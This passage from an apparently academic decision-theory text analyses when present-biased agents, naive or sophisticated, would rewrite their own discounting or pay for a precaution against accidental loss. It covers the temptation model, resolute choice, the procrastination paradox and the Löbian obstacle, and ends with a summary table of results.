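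- If β̂ is below 0.842, the agent expects tomorrow's self to be tempted to wait too. It rewrites itself after a delay of at most a day. A fully sophisticated agent is in this group.

An agent that never rewrites itself may therefore be unaware of the problem, or aware of it and planning to fix it. Information about its present bias would help the unaware agent. For the agent that plans to fix the problem, a lower cost would also be enough. If the rewrite cost 76 or less, a day's delay would no longer seem worthwhile, and any agent that saw the need for the rewrite would make it at once. But an agent with a β̂ above 0.9 would have no reason to make even a free rewrite.

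With hyperbolic weights, the timing of the rewrite also determines which preferences the agent keeps, because each self would freeze its own. In the earlier choice between 16 on one day and 21 on the next, the agent prefers the 21 three days before the first reward and the 16 two days before. If it rewrites itself three days before, it will wait for the 21, but if it delays the rewrite by one day, it will freeze the opposite preference and take the 16.

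The agent would then be consistent, but its preferences would differ from those of the self that first wanted the rewrite. A sophisticated agent foresees this, which gives it another reason to rewrite itself promptly. The reason is weak in this case, because three days ahead the agent values the 21 at only 0.2 more than the 16. It is weaker still in the β–δ model, because all the selves agree about every date beyond the next rewrite. A day's delay only lets one more self act on its bias before the change takes effect.

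### A costly precaution

The same analysis applies to a precaution against an accident. Suppose the agent faces a 0.2% chance each day of losing 10,000, and can remove this risk for good by paying 100 once. The expected loss is 20 a day, so the precaution again costs 100 and yields 20 a day.

A naive agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99 never takes the precaution, even if it knows the exact risk and cares about the loss. Each day it sees that waiting one more day adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk, and it expects to take the precaution tomorrow. Over a year, its chance of at least one loss is about 52%. A sophisticated agent waits at most a day, which adds at most 0.2 percentage points to its risk.

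The naive agent's inaction depends on the size of the risk, the price and the lack of a deadline. If the risk were 0.27% a day, waiting would be too risky and the agent would take the precaution immediately. It would also act immediately if the price fell from 100 to 76 instead. If the price and risk stayed the same but the offer ended after thirty days, the agent would wait until the last day and then pay, after running a cumulative risk of about 6%.

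A fully naive agent sees no need to rewrite itself, even if doing so would take no effort, but it understands why the precaution matters and would take it at once if it were effortless. Designers who see an agent take every easy precaution cannot conclude that it would also repair its own discounting, or that it would take precautions that require more effort.

If the rewrite is free, a sophisticated agent makes it today and leaves the precaution for tomorrow. Today's self prefers to take the precaution tomorrow, and the rewrite ensures that tomorrow's self won't postpone it again. After the rewrite, tomorrow's self values acting at once at 1,880 and waiting another day at about 1,861, so it acts. Self-modification guarantees that the delay is short but doesn't eliminate it, because today's self doesn't want to correct its own present bias.

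### What the other accounts imply

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, preferences don't change as a date approaches, so the agent has no inconsistent weights to repair. It might still want to delete a temptation to spare itself the effort of resisting. An urge to postpone wouldn't make it put off the deletion or the precaution, because the urge would be just as strong tomorrow. It would refuse the precaution forever only if resisting the urge added more than 1,880 to the precaution's cost.

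A resolute agent doesn't need to change its weights either, because it already carries out Monday's plan on Tuesday, including any plan to take the precaution then. The rewrite achieves the same result without assuming that old plans have authority, which Hedden denies. After the rewrite, Tuesday's self values the 30 more than the 16, so it does what Monday's self wanted by following its own current preferences.

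In the proof-based paradox, an agent with no present bias that trusts its successors completely may never press a button if it thinks waiting loses nothing. Postponing the precaution loses 20 a day, so an agent with a sound theory can't prove that waiting is just as good, and it takes the precaution at once. It would be vulnerable to the paradox if the precaution were free and worked equally well whenever it was taken. The Löbian obstacle is a greater problem for the rewrite than the paradox is, because an agent that couldn't prove its rewritten successor safe would leave itself unchanged, even if it could see that each day's delay was harmful.

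The table gives the results for the two acts. In every row but the last, β is 0.8, δ is 0.99 and each act yields 20 a day. The last row is for an agent with no present bias, in a version of the example where waiting loses nothing.

| What the agent believes about its later selves | Cost | Last date for acting | Rewrite | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicts their bias (β̂ = 0.8) | Free | None or fixed | At once | At once |
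| Correctly predicts their bias (β̂ = 0.8) | 100 | None or fixed | Bounded delay, at most a day | Bounded delay, at most a day |
| Expects too little bias (β̂ = 0.85) | Free | None or fixed | At once | At once |
| Expects too little bias (β̂ = 0.85) | 100 | None | Never | Never |
| Expects too little bias (β̂ = 0.85) | 100 | Fixed | Bounded delay, until the last date | Bounded delay, until the last date |
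| Expects no bias (β̂ = 1) | Free | None or fixed | Never | At once |
| Expects no bias (β̂ = 1) | 100 | None | Never | Never |
| Expects no bias (β̂ = 1) | 100 | Fixed | Never | Bounded delay, until the last date |
| Accepts whatever they conclude | Free | None | Never | Never |
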